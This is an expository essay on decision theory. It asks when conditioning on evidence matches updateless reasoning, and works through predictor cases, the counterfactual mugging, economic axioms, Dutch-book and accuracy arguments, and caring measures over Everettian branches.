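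In Fallenstein's example, a predictor creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a button. Suppose again that pressing lowers the value of the outcome by 1 and that the predictor errs 1% of the time. Suppose also that, apart from that loss, the world is worth 10 whether or not the agent exists. We can describe the same situation by subtracting 20 from every value, so that the world is worth −10.

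| Rule | World worth 10: press | World worth 10: refuse | World worth −10: press | World worth −10: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 9.01 | 10 | −10.99 | −10 |
| Conditional | 9 | 10 | −11 | −10 |
| Indifference | 8.91 | 0.1 | −10.89 | −0.1 |

Under the prior and conditional rules, the agent refuses on both scales. Under the indifference rule, it presses on the first scale and refuses on the second, although only the numbering has changed. So here an agent that conditions avoids a mistake that an indifferent agent can make. If the predictor never erred, the conditional rule would give refusing no score, because the agent would be dividing zero by zero. The indifference rule would give refusing a score of zero, and the agent would press whenever the world it would find itself in, cost included, was worth more than zero.

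The trader's messages raise the same difficulty. The chance of getting a message is 0.996 for a trader that would pay and 0.004 for one that would refuse. If we measure utility as money lost, in millions of dollars, the indifference rule scores paying at 0.996 × −100 = −99.6 and refusing at 0.004 × −150 = −0.6, so the trader refuses. If we measure it as total wealth, starting from $1,000 million, paying scores 0.996 × 900 = 896.4 and refusing scores 0.004 × 850 = 3.4, so the trader pays. Under the conditional rule, the trader pays on either scale.

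Could we save the translation by choosing the right value for worlds without the observer? Call that value z, and let V(π) be a policy's score under the conditional rule. The indifference rule then gives each policy

D(π) × V(π) + (1 − D(π)) × z = z + D(π) × (V(π) − z)

If z equals the highest V that any policy achieves, the best policy under the conditional rule scores exactly z, and any worse policy with some chance of producing the observer scores less. This z works, but we can only find it by first solving the problem with the conditional rule, and it changes from problem to problem. For the trader it is −100, so a day with no message counts as exactly as bad as losing $100 million, and merely ceasing to care about the excluded worlds would not lead anyone to that number.

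Economists who study health also set utility after death at zero. Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), start with a model in which lifetime utility is the number of years a person expects to live times the utility of each year. In most of economics, adding a constant to utility changes no choices, but here it makes people value a longer life more, relative to consumption. In a related model, Jones considers an agent deciding whether to do research that will probably raise its consumption but has a small chance of killing it. Suppose success would raise utility from 10 to 11 and the risk of death is 5%. The research is worth doing, since 0.95 × 11 = 10.45 is more than 10. If we add 100 to the utility of being alive and leave death at zero, it isn't worth doing, since 0.95 × 111 = 105.45 is less than 110. In these models the constant represents how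 much better it is to be alive than dead, which people reveal by what they will pay to live longer.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar assumption explicit in an objection to the theory, under which an agent asks what would follow if the theory itself recommended each option. He imagines a man deciding whether to have children, which would make the man miserable. The man's father probably faced the same choice and followed the same theory, so if the theory recommended against having children, the man might not exist. Schwarz stipulates that the man highly values existing, even miserably, and concludes that the theory recommends having children. If the man instead rated a miserable life below never having lived, he would lose this reason to have children. Under the conditional rule, he would compare only lives in which he exists, so his view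 of non-existence wouldn't matter and he would stay childless.

Fallenstein's main complaint against the indifference rule as an account of updating is that an agent that adopts it just to imitate conditioning has to assign a value to never having existed. We may well have views about how good or bad that would be, but they play no part in ordinary updating.

### How far the translation holds

If an agent's chance of making an observation is the same under every policy, conditioning on the observation leads to exactly the same behavior as ceasing to care about the worlds it rules out. This is true of nearly all the evidence people get, such as weather forecasts, and, less obviously, of the counterfactual mugging. When the chance depends on the policy, it also matters that conditioning divides by that chance, and this division is hard to describe as a kind of caring. For example, if a policy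 would lead the agent to make the observation in only one of a hundred equally likely worlds, the agent would have to care about that world a hundred times as much as before when evaluating that policy.

Fallenstein concluded that trying to update in general is "just hopeless" and that agents should follow the prior rule. Later work tries to save updating by changing what the agent believes. If a predictor works by simulating you, you should perhaps give some probability to being the simulation, and a causal reasoner with that belief may act as the prior rule recommends. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study generalisations of this approach in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* They consider a broad class of theories about where you might be located, and prove that there is a simple problem in which none of these theories permits the single best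 policy under the prior rule. When they drop one of their assumptions and allow a wider class of theories, they find problems where such a theory permits every policy that gives each option some chance, even though some of these policies do better than others. Adjusting beliefs can therefore imitate the prior rule in some cases, but these theories don't do it in general.

### Preferences that someone could have

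The indifference rule might still describe what an agent really wants. Fallenstein accepts this possibility, and told a reader that specifying what people should value isn't part of decision theory. The reader had imagined someone who cares whether things go well in his own world but not in others, and Fallenstein agreed that such a person should refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging. The reader also ranked every outcome in other worlds below a good outcome in the person's own world and above a bad one. That ranking sets the zero point, though its position makes no difference in the mugging.

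An agent with these preferences who presses the button in 2100 is correctly following the prior rule with unusual utilities. Fallenstein claims that people don't have such utilities, and the details of the story support this. You wake up in 2100 whether or not you get the button, and you are equally likely to wake up in a surviving world whether you would press or refuse. So even a thorough egoist who dreads waking up among the last humans has no reason to press. You would have to care only about the version of yourself holding the box, and not at all about the one who was the same person until a few seconds ago and then didn't get a box, and I can't think of anyone who cares like that.

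Fallenstein also argued from a personal reaction to imagining being a merely possible person whose choices still affected the real world: "I definitely don't completely stop caring." Other people may answer differently. The reader who proposed the indifferent preferences thought that someone might say "Analogues of me still aren't me" and keep the $100. Many people share that reaction to the counterfactual mugging, but it is weak evidence of indifference, because most of them would probably add that the tails world doesn't exist. Dai suggested that people might care less about such worlds without ceasing to care altogether, which would also explain refusing when the prize is only slightly larger than the payment. Demski, though sympathetic to updateless theories, allows in *Coherent care* that fully updateful behaviour would be correct for an agent whose possible values differ finely enough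 from world to world. The button example is a convincing argument against one extreme form of indifference, but people could still care much more about the world they are in than about the others.

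## When does dropping the excluded worlds make no difference?

Conditioning rarely causes problems in everyday life. When a stallholder hears that it won't be sunny and packs soup, she ignores the sunny world, but this does no harm there because her counterpart hears a different forecast and packs her own stall. Conditioning causes trouble in the button and counterfactual mugging cases because a predictor connects worlds that are normally separate.

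### One term for each observation

Let o(w) be the observation the agent makes in world w, and suppose its policy has no influence on which observation that is. Suppose also that how things go in w depends only on what the agent does after o(w). The value of a policy π under the prior is then

V(π) = Σ p(w) × u(π(o(w)), w)

If we group the worlds by observation, the sum splits into one term for each observation o:

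V(π) = Σ over o of [ Σ p(w) × u(π(o), w), summing over worlds where the agent observes o ]

Each term depends only on the act the policy prescribes after the corresponding observation, so we can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each observation separately. Each term is also the sum over the worlds that remain after conditioning, before their probabilities are rescaled. An agent that updates first and then picks the best act therefore makes the same choices, except possibly when acts tie.

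The stallholder's forecast either rules out sun or promises it, which gives her four policies.

| Policy | Term for "no sun" | Term for "sun" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (umbrellas and sunglasses) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Always B (soup) | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| B if sun is ruled out, A if it is sunny | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| A if sun is ruled out, B if it is sunny | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

She preferred A when she had to choose one load for all weathers, but the plan she likes best in advance is to switch to soup if the forecast rules out sun. When she switches after the forecast, she is following the plan she would have made the night before.

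She would also pack the soup if she had never stopped caring about the sunny world. If that world keeps its full weight of 0.2 and her counterpart there sells sunglasses, A scores 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.0 and B scores 2.3 + 2.0 = 4.3. The sunny world adds the same 2.0 to both options, and if she cared half as much about it, it would add 1.0 to both. In problems like this, nobody has to decide whether to stop caring about excluded worlds, because the choice between the options doesn't affect what happens in them. Most situations are like this one, which fits Dai's remark that updating is an approximation that works in most situations.

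A simple test for whether a problem splits up in this way is whether combining parts of two equally good best plans gives another plan that is just as good. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, describe a commuter who has two best plans. One is to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, and the other is to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. If there is one term for each kind of weather, driving in the rain and walking in the sun is just as good, because driving and taking the bus must both maximise the rainy term. But suppose the commuter's employer has a good enough sense of its staff to predict how they would travel, and reserves its parking spaces for people it expects to cycle on dry days. What the commuter would do in the sun then affects how well driving goes in the rain, and the mixed plan may be a bad one.

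### Two axioms and a theorem

Economists usually start from preferences and ask which properties of them lead to conditioning. They use Savage's notion of an act, which assigns an outcome to every world. Here A is the act with outcomes 4, 0, 10, and B is the act with outcomes 1, 6, 0. For any acts f and g and any event E, fEg is the act that has f's outcomes in E and g's outcomes everywhere else. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) states the two standard axioms as follows.

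- *Dynamic consistency*: f is at least as good as g given E exactly when fEg is at least as good as g beforehand.
- *Consequentialism*: if f and g have the same outcomes throughout E, they are equally good given E.

Let E be "no sun". The act BEA is soup in rain or cloud and sunglasses in the sun. It is the best policy in the table, scoring 4.3 against 4.0 for A, so dynamic consistency requires the stallholder to prefer B to A once she knows E. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* explains that one direction of this axiom is about planning ahead, and the other requires an agent who prefers f after seeing E to be willing to have committed to f earlier.

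Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, formally proved a connection that economists had long taken for granted. As Kovach (2021) summarises the result in *Conservative Updating*, an agent that maximises expected utility both before and after learning something satisfies the two axioms if and only if it updates by conditioning. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency "the primary justification for Bayesian updating".

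*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) includes a short proof for a closely related setting, and the stallholder's numbers illustrate the idea. Before the forecast, she compares two prizes, both cancelled if the forecast is for sun. The first is worth 1 unit of utility if it rains, and the second is worth 0.625 units whether it rains or not. She is indifferent because their expected utilities are equal: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. By dynamic consistency, she must still be indifferent after a forecast of no sun. She now maximises expected utility with some new weight on rain, and she can be indifferent only if that weight is 0.625. The same method fixes the weight of every other world in E, and these are the weights that conditioning gives.

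The proof does not depend on 0.5 being a belief. It would also hold if the stallholder were indifferent because she cared about the rainy world to degree 0.5. It does assume that a unit of utility has the same value in every world, both before and after the forecast, which is the usual convention for dividing the products into weights and utilities. Ghirardato's theorem therefore supports conditioning a caring measure as much as it supports conditioning a belief.

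The theorem doesn't cover null events, which are events the agent gave probability zero. *Inertial Updating* (2023) calls it a major drawback of the standard model that dynamic consistency doesn't restrict beliefs after such events. On the care reading, these are cases where an agent finds itself in a world it never cared about. If Matolcsi had given dragon worlds a weight of exactly zero and then met a dragon, neither axiom would help him decide which dragon worlds to start caring about.

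### The axiom that ends the caring

Bastianello and colleagues point out that one of Ghirardato's two axioms, dynamic consistency in the form given above, already implies the other, consequentialism. If f and g agree throughout E, then fEg is g, so dynamic consistency requires f and g to be equally good given E.

To see what consequentialism contributes by itself, we can weaken dynamic consistency so that it applies only to acts with the same outcomes outside E. The weak version requires the agent to rank two such acts the same way before and after learning E. Adding consequentialism restores the full axiom. Given E, consequentialism makes f as good as fEg, and fEg has the same outcomes as g outside E, so the weak version applies to fEg and g.

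Without consequentialism, the weak version allows an agent never to update. Suppose the stallholder hears the forecast and goes on ranking every act by her original weights. She can't violate the weak version, because none of her preferences has changed. But she violates consequentialism, because she still prefers selling soup in rain or cloud and sunglasses in the sun to selling soup in all three, although the two acts differ only in the sun, which the forecast has ruled out.

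Weak dynamic consistency therefore places no direct condition on how to rank two acts that differ outside E. Consequentialism adds one by giving outcomes outside E no weight. The economist Galanis describes it as requiring that preferences after news not depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or unrealised events. On the care reading, consequentialism is the axiom that makes the agent stop caring about excluded worlds.

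In ordinary problems the axiom of consequentialism changes nothing, because the options still open to the agent differ only within E. But suppose again that a predictor stocks the sunny stall with whatever it predicts the stallholder will load in rain or cloud. Her choice after a forecast of no sun then also affects what happens in the sun. Under consequentialism she should ignore that effect and load soup (B), but under her original weights a policy of loading A is worth 4.0 and a policy of loading B only 2.3.

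These cases are consistent with Ghirardato's theorem. A stallholder who conditions still satisfies both axioms, because the axioms cover every conceivable act, including soup in rain or cloud and sunglasses in the sun. She prefers that act to A beforehand, so she correctly prefers B given no sun. But the predictor has made that act impossible. Her later preferences still agree with her earlier ones, as the theorem implies, but following them no longer carries out the best plan she could have made. The counterfactual mugging has the same structure, with a choice between "pay on heads and get what a payer gets on tails" and "refuse on heads and get what a refuser gets".

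A similar restriction applies to the result that people who maximise expected utility never reverse their preferences as they learn, which *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) describes as well known. In the paper's own model, nature chooses a state at the first step and makes no more moves. The outcome depends only on that state and on what the agent does in it, so the model cannot include a predictor who looks at what the agent would have done in another state.

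### Half-dropping a world

Some people update only part of the way. Kovach studies agents whose new weights are a mixture of the old weights and the conditioned ones:

new weight = δ × prior weight + (1 − δ) × conditioned weight

Here δ ranges from 0, for someone who conditions fully, to 1, for someone who ignores the news. Kovach gives the example of a person who favours coal but concedes that alternative energy would be better if climate change is happening. After learning of the scientific consensus that it is, this person may still favour coal.

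With δ at 0.5, a forecast of no sun leaves the stallholder with weights of 0.5625 on rain, 0.3375 on cloud and 0.1 on sun. Suppose first that the 0.1 is doubt, meaning she thinks the forecast could be wrong and the sun could shine on the stall she is loading. A then scores 3.25 and B about 2.59, so she packs the sunglasses, as she would for any δ above about 0.18.

Suppose instead that she trusts the forecast completely, and the 0.1 is her concern for a sunny world where her counterpart loads her own stall. Whatever happens in that world adds the same amount to both of her options. The mixture also keeps rain and cloud in their old ratio of five to three, so she packs the soup for every δ from 0 to 1. With the same three weights, she would pack the other load if the 0.1 were her degree of belief in sun. If an agent lets an excluded world influence an ordinary choice like this one, the likelier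 explanation is that it doesn't fully believe the evidence.

### Machina on risk already borne

So far, the case for consequentialism is that it does no harm when worlds are separate. The axiom also matters in a dispute about people whose preferences don't fit expected utility. Some economists argued that such people will depart from their own plans and can be led into losing money as a result. Mark Machina defended them in a survey article, *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). As Gul and Lantto report, he replied that the standard arguments against such people tacitly assume consequentialism. He regarded that as begging the question, because consequentialism is the separability these people reject, applied over time. For them, a risk they ran that didn't come true is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being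 irrelevant.

An example from the economist Peter Diamond, discussed in Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, makes this easier to accept. Someone must give an indivisible good to Robbie or to Bobbie. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either, because a toss gives both a chance. Suppose she tosses, and Robbie wins. If she could toss again, she would face the same three options as before, and if only the future matters, she should prefer another toss to handing the good over. The same would be true after every toss, so Robbie would never get anything. A sensible person gives him the good because Bobbie has had his chance. That chance consisted of worlds where the coin landed the other way, which she now knows are excluded. The "Mom" example in Machina's article is also about fairness in giving away something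 that can't be divided.

One reply is to count the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome. "Robbie gets it after a fair toss" is then a better outcome than "Robbie gets it", and she can give it to him while considering only the future. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to redescribe the case this way. Doing so is convenient but suspicious, in the same way as explaining away every change of taste by describing the options more finely.

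Gul and Lantto concede that Machina's argument is compelling, and look for a weaker requirement to replace consequentialism. If a prospect was among the best on offer at the start, and later it is still available and nothing new has become available, it should still be among the best. The agent can't be disappointed, because the prize it was aiming for is still there, and it can't be elated, because its options haven't improved. They prove that for agents with otherwise well-behaved preferences, this requirement is equivalent to betweenness, which says that anyone indifferent between two gambles is also indifferent between them and any mixture of them. A person who prefers a coin toss between two outcomes to getting either one for certain violates even betweenness, and Gul and Lantto suggest that such concerns about equity may matter less for a theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

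Machina's argument removes one objection to an agent who wants to keep caring about excluded worlds. An agent can violate consequentialism and still make a plan once and carry it out, so the violation alone doesn't make it inconsistent. Bradley and Stefánsson call such an agent *resolute*. They contrast it with a *sophisticated* agent, which predicts its own later choices and plans around them, and they report that most decision theorists think rationality requires sophistication. Economists have also worked out detailed rules that resemble resolute choice. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) describes rules by Hanany and Klibanoff that keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism, for agents who are reluctant to rely on any single set of probabilities.

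But Machina's agents and the stallholder have different reasons to look beyond the worlds that remain. For Machina's agents, the value of an outcome in one world depends on what happens in others, so their preferences don't split into a separate term for each observation. Expected utility rules this out by assuming Independence, which *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* describes as the idea that what you want to happen in one possible world doesn't depend on what you think happens in others. The stallholder's preferences satisfy Independence, so having risked a sunny day gives her no reason to load anything but soup. Only the predictor gives her a reason, by connecting what happens in one world to what happens in another. Someone who accepts expected utility and thinks she should load the sunglasses therefore needs an argument about predictors and can't use Machina's.

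Halpern and Leung give a more everyday case where considering lost options seems to help. A student with an exam in two days can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both. Halpern and Leung model her as minimising regret, the gap between what she gets and the best she could have got. If she measures regret only against the plans still open to her, she can plan to study tomorrow, then play again when tomorrow comes. Halpern and Leung prove that she never reverses her plan if she also counts the plans she has already given up and learns nothing new in the meantime. Once she gets new information, counting those plans is no longer enough to rule out reversals. The plans she gave up are also her own forgone opportunities, which are not the same as worlds that evidence has excluded.

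### Losing money for certain

Philosophers also defend conditioning by its effects. The best-known argument concerns a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss even though the person taking them considers each one fair. The usual form of the argument is about prices at a single moment, which *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* calls the "statics". A version about prices over time is supposed to justify updating.

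Suppose that after a forecast of no sun the stallholder would price a $1 bet on rain at 50 cents, when conditioning would give 62.5 cents. A bookmaker who knows this can make her lose 10 cents whatever the forecast. Before the forecast, he sells her a ticket for 62.5 cents that pays $1 if it rains, with a refund if the forecast is for sun. He also offers a side bet in which she wins 2.5 cents if the forecast rules out sun and loses 10 cents if it doesn't. Both bets are fair by her prior. If the forecast is for sun, she gets her refund and loses 10 cents on the side bet. If it rules out sun, he buys the ticket back for 50 cents, so she loses 12.5 cents on the ticket and wins 2.5 cents on the side bet, for a net loss of 10 cents.

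This argument also works on the care reading. For a caring agent, a bet is fair if its gains and losses balance when she weights each by how much she cares about the world where it occurs. She still ends up ten cents poorer in every world, and nobody who values money in those worlds can want that, whatever the weights mean.

However, the bookmaker can punish her only for changing the ratio between rain and cloud, not for continuing to care about the sun. Consider an updateless stallholder who can buy the $1 ticket on rain for a price q after a forecast of no sun. Buying gains her 1 − q in the rain, loses her q under cloud, and changes nothing in the sun, where she never gets the offer. She breaks even when 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.3 × q, which gives q = 0.625. Someone who has updated would name the same price, so the bookmaker can't tell them apart. The argument assumes that a trade after one forecast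 has no effect on what happens after the other. Under that assumption, it gives a reason to behave as though you had conditioned, but no reason to prefer an agent that has really dropped the excluded worlds.

### Expected accuracy

Another defence appeals to truth instead of money. Suppose the stallholder wants a number for rain that is as close as possible to 1 if it rains and to 0 if it doesn't, and she measures her error by squaring the distance. If she adopts the number x after a forecast of no sun, the worlds that fit the forecast contribute an expected error of

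0.5 × (1 − x)² + 0.3 × x²

This is smallest when x is 0.625, at 0.1875. Keeping 0.5 would give 0.2, so judged by her own prior, she should plan to condition. As with the policies, the sum has a separate part for each observation, because her error in the sunny world depends only on the number she adopts there.

This defence is weaker on the care reading, because a degree of concern for rainy worlds, like a parent's concern for a child, can't be close to or far from the truth as a belief can. We can still make sense of the calculation if the stallholder cares to degree 0.5 about her rainy counterpart having an accurate number, and to degree 0.3 about her cloudy counterpart having one. The two counterparts have seen the same forecast and must share a number, and 0.625 is the best compromise. But then the argument is about which number they should announce, and it doesn't settle how much either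 of them should care about the sunny world.

It also needs its own kind of separability. Suppose a predictor gives the sunny counterpart an accurate forecast only if the stallholder would announce a probability of 1 for rain after a forecast of no sun, and otherwise misleads her. If the stallholder wants to be accurate across all the worlds she started with, announcing a very inaccurate number in the cloudy world might be worth the improvement in the sunny one, but conditioning ignores this trade-off.

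### The value of free information

The last defence is that an agent who conditions never has a reason to turn down free evidence. Without a forecast, the stallholder's best option is A, worth 4.0. Acting on a forecast is worth 4.3, so the forecast adds 0.3. In general, free evidence can't lower the value of the best plan, since one plan is to ignore the evidence. When the problem splits by observation, an agent who conditions carries out the best plan, so it never expects to do worse by getting free evidence.

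This defence also works on the care reading. The 0.3 is an improvement across the worlds the stallholder cares about, weighted by how much she cared about each before she heard a forecast. But as with the Dutch book, an updateless agent does just as well, because it carries out the same plan. The defence fails when what she does after one forecast affects the outcome after another.

Conditioning loses utility when the predictor stocks the sunny stall. If the stallholder hears no forecast, she loads A, and the predictor stocks the sunny stall with A too, for a total of 4.0. If she hears a forecast that rules out sun and conditions on it, she loads soup. The predictor foresees this and puts soup in the sunny stall as well, where nobody wants it, so the total falls to 2.3. An updateless stallholder loads A despite the forecast and keeps the 4.0, so the forecast neither helps nor harms her. A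 stallholder who knows she will condition would be willing, the night before, to give up almost 1.7 units of utility to avoid hearing the forecast.

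## What if the excluded worlds or people are real?

An agent that stops caring about the worlds its evidence rules out can't always justify this by saying they aren't real. The stallholder can say it about the sunny world, and most people would think she needs no other reason. But on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the result you didn't see also happened, to someone who was you until a moment ago. And if the universe is large enough, somebody somewhere makes every observation you could have made.

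### Caring about future branches

According to the many-worlds (or Everett) interpretation, every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs. If a device measures whether a particle's spin is up or down, the universe splits into a branch where the device shows "up" and a branch where it shows "down", with a successor of the experimenter in each. Each branch has a weight, and the weights sum to one. Physicists ordinarily treat the weights as probabilities, following the Born rule. But it is hard to see what the probability of a result could be if every result is certain to occur.

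Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, answers that an agent should care about her future branches in proportion to their weights, and calls these degrees of care a caring measure. Greaves's measure covers the branches ahead of a single agent, while Dai's covers whole possible worlds. All the branches together make up one possible world, so seeing "up" excludes a branch and the people in it without excluding any possible world.

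In one of Greaves's examples, an agent who hates olives can sign a form before a measurement. If she signs, the experimenters will force-feed olives to her successor in the "up" branch and give chocolate to her successor in the "down" branch. If she doesn't sign, neither successor gets anything. Suppose chocolate is worth 1 to her and olives −1, and the branch weights are 0.3 for up and 0.7 for down. Signing scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so she signs. She knows that one successor will get olives and the other chocolate, so she isn't uncertain about anything.

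Greaves bases this on the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of survival, according to which caring about your own future only means caring about later people who are connected to you in the right way, for example by memory and character. Both successors are connected to Alice in this way, so she has the usual reason to care about both.

After the measurement, the Alice who saw "up" is eating olives and the Alice who saw "down" is eating chocolate, and both are equally real. Each continues the earlier Alice, but neither continues the other. If up-Alice cares only about people who will continue her, she no longer cares about down-Alice. In a later paper, *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, Greaves leaves out of the model any parallel branch that the agent is certain she isn't on, because such branches are irrelevant to her decisions and beliefs. She compares this to leaving out possible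 worlds that the agent is certain aren't actual.

An ordinary agent and up-Alice do the same arithmetic for different reasons. The ordinary agent stops caring about a world because she thinks it isn't real, while up-Alice stops caring about down-Alice's branch because it isn't in her future. Up-Alice is following an indexical rule, like a football supporter who cheers for whatever town she lives in.

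Up-Alice also has a use for rescaling. Her branch had a weight of 0.3, but that doesn't make her care about her future only three-tenths as much as Alice did. Finkelstein (2009) points out in *Has the Born rule been proven?* that an agent who follows the Born rule must care about the weights of the branches ahead of her, but her successors won't care about the weight of the branch they are in, and may not even know it.

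### Price's objections

The philosopher Huw Price doubts that a branch's weight can justify caring about it less. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (Price 2008) mainly concerns choices made before a measurement, but his objections also apply to what an agent does afterwards.

He imagines losing a leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. A hospital offers to grow him a new leg, with a small risk that he will end up with no legs, and he thinks it reasonable to accept. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, take a leg from the copy and attach it to him, and that the legless copy will wake up in another ward. He is now much less happy about the operation, and he doesn't feel any better when he hears that the other ward is in a branch with a very low weight.

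In the first version, if the operation goes well, Price can forget about the man who might have lost both legs. "I have no duty of care to a Man Who Never Was," he writes. He could also mostly ignore this man before the operation, because he was confident that the man would never exist. Price thinks we are entitled to discount unlikely outcomes because we are confident they won't be real. A low-weight branch is certain to be real, so its low weight can't justify a discount in the same way.

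This is even clearer after the split. When Price wakes with two legs, he learns which of the two patients he is, but the man in the other ward is no better off. If Price now stops caring about that man, he can't give the usual reason, which is that the man isn't real.

A second objection is about what survival means. Suppose you must make a decision that affects a group of children, all of whom you care about equally, and you then learn that you will be reincarnated as one of them. If you will still care about the whole group, the news doesn't affect your decision. If you will care only about the child you become, Price says that the later person isn't you in any sense that matters to the decision, because his concerns are more selfish than yours. By this standard, up-Alice has changed her values if she cares only about her own branch. Greaves could reply that up-Alice follows the same indexical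 rule as before, but Price argues that decision theory doesn't require an agent to have that rule.

Price also reports that Greaves, in a panel discussion, suggested that dividing goods among your successors is more like ordinary risk than like dividing goods among different people, because all the successors are you. Price answers that the only "me" that matters in decision theory is the one making the choice. Even if Greaves is right about choices made before the measurement, the defence doesn't apply afterwards, because up-Alice and down-Alice are then different people. A choice that helps one at the other's expense therefore raises ordinary questions of fairness.

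None of this shows that up-Alice must go on caring about down-Alice. Price's principle is "Where goes ontology, there a possible preference", meaning that an agent may have preferences about anything real. He adds that rationality doesn't determine which preferences to have. So if down-Alice exists, up-Alice can care about her or not without being irrational.

### When does the other branch matter?

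Up-Alice's attitude to the other branch usually makes no difference to her choice. One branch can't causally affect another once they have split, as Wallace (2009) notes in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*. So whatever happens to down-Alice adds the same amount to the value of each of up-Alice's options, just as the sunny world did for the stallholder.

A predictor can change this, because it can learn about you before the split. Suppose the coin in the counterfactual mugging is a quantum measurement, with a weight of 0.5 for each side, so that your counterpart on the tails branch really exists. Before the toss, Greaves's rule favours paying the $100, since 0.5 × −100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 450. After the toss, the tails branch isn't in your future, so the same rule favours keeping the money. But if you are someone who refuses, a real person who shares your past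 up to the toss goes without the $1,000.

The other branch can also matter without a predictor, if the value of what happens in one branch depends on what happens in another. Finkelstein imagines an egalitarian who wants his descendants in different branches to fare as equally as possible. After a split, each of his two successors has a child. Each successor has only one of these grandchildren as a descendant, so neither shares the egalitarian's concern for equality between them. Suppose one grandchild will get $2, and the other's parent can choose between $2 and $3 for his own child. If the egalitarian cared enough about equality, he would choose $2, but the parent would choose $3.

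Wallace's proof has an axiom that rules out conflicts like this. He argues that if you accept a conflict of interest with your successors, you stop seeing them as yourself. He grants that isolated conflicts might not be irrational, but he thinks widespread conflict would make it impossible to act, because agents branch trillions of times a second. Finkelstein replies that nobody makes decisions trillions of times a second, and that people often have concerns they know their future selves won't share. This reply seems fair in the egalitarian's case, because even frequent branching causes trouble only when his successors face a choice on which they disagree with him.

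### Evidence that somebody was bound to see

Scientists need updating to test theories as well as to make decisions, and testing theories is harder if every result occurs. Suppose Alice has credence 0.5 in a many-worlds theory on which the "up" branch has weight 0.9, and credence 0.5 in a rival theory on which only one result occurs, with a 0.5 chance of "up". She then sees "up".

She might reason that the many-worlds theory made it certain that someone would see "up", while the rival theory gave "up" a chance of one half. Her credence in many worlds would then rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two-thirds. But it would also rise to two-thirds if she saw "down", since someone was certain to see that too. Greaves considers this absurd, because the many-worlds theory would gain support whatever the experiment showed.

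Greaves instead has Alice multiply her credence in the theory by how much she cares about each branch, and then condition as usual. "Up" under many worlds gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and "up" under the rival gets 0.25, so seeing "up" raises her credence in many worlds to 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64. Seeing "down" lowers it to 0.05 / 0.30, or about 0.17. Her degree of care for a branch is used here as a chance would be in ordinary statistics. Greaves argues, in part, that Alice's care for the branches determines which bets she accepts before the measurement, so a bookmaker could exploit her if she updated in any other way.

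Greaves raises an objection to this by asking how what I should believe now could depend on how much someone yesterday would have cared about my branch. But an agent who has split and hasn't yet looked at the device is uncertain which branch she is on, and she can set her credences by the branch weights without asking what her predecessor cared about. The argument from care then shows that the earlier and later agents agree on how to update.

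*The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) argues that even if branch weights measure care, our credences in scientific theories can't measure how much we care about our counterparts in the worlds those theories describe. It calls letting such concern influence a credence "a paradigmatic example of epistemic irrationality". This is a serious problem for Dai's reading if only one of two rival theories is true, because then there is a fact for the credence to be right or wrong about. Dai could reply that the worlds of both theories are real. But then we could use evidence for a theory only to learn which of these worlds we might be in, not to find out which theory is true in the ordinary sense.

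### The calculator

The trouble with "someone saw this" also arises outside quantum mechanics. In a very large universe with enough randomness, for every observation you could make, some copy of you makes it, whichever theory is true. Your observation then excludes people (the copies who saw something else) but no worlds.

The computer scientist Paul Christiano found that combining this with ordinary updating can lead to very bad bets. Let X be a mathematical statement that you can't check in your head and consider 50% likely. A calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, at random, displays that X is true. Someone offers you a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At 99% confidence, the bet loses $9.01 on average (0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01), so you should refuse.

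Suppose N copies of you each have a calculator, and every copy whose calculator shows "true" is offered the bet. You care equally about everyone's winnings. You are an evidential reasoner, so you take into account that if you accept the bet, every copy who saw "true" accepts it too. Christiano treats uncertainty about mathematics like any other uncertainty, so we can put the two possibilities in a table.

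| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copies who see "true" | 0.99N | 0.01N |
| Total winnings if they bet | $0.99N | −$10N |

If you first update on your calculator's answer, the weights become 0.99 and 0.01. Taking the bet then scores 0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N = 0.88N, a gain of 88 cents per copy, so you accept. You would accept even if a loss cost $9,800, as though you were 99.99% sure of X.

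If you skip the update and keep the prior weights, taking the bet scores 0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 10N ≈ −4.5N, a loss of about $4.50 per copy, so you refuse. In this version you start refusing once the possible loss exceeds $99, the same threshold you would use with 99% confidence.

We can check which answer is right by imagining 200 such statements, half of them true, with 100 copies facing each one. For each of the 100 true statements, 99 copies win $1 each, for a total of $9,900. For each of the 100 false ones, one copy loses $1,000, for a total of $100,000. Overall, the copies lose $90,100, so the bet is as bad as it looked.

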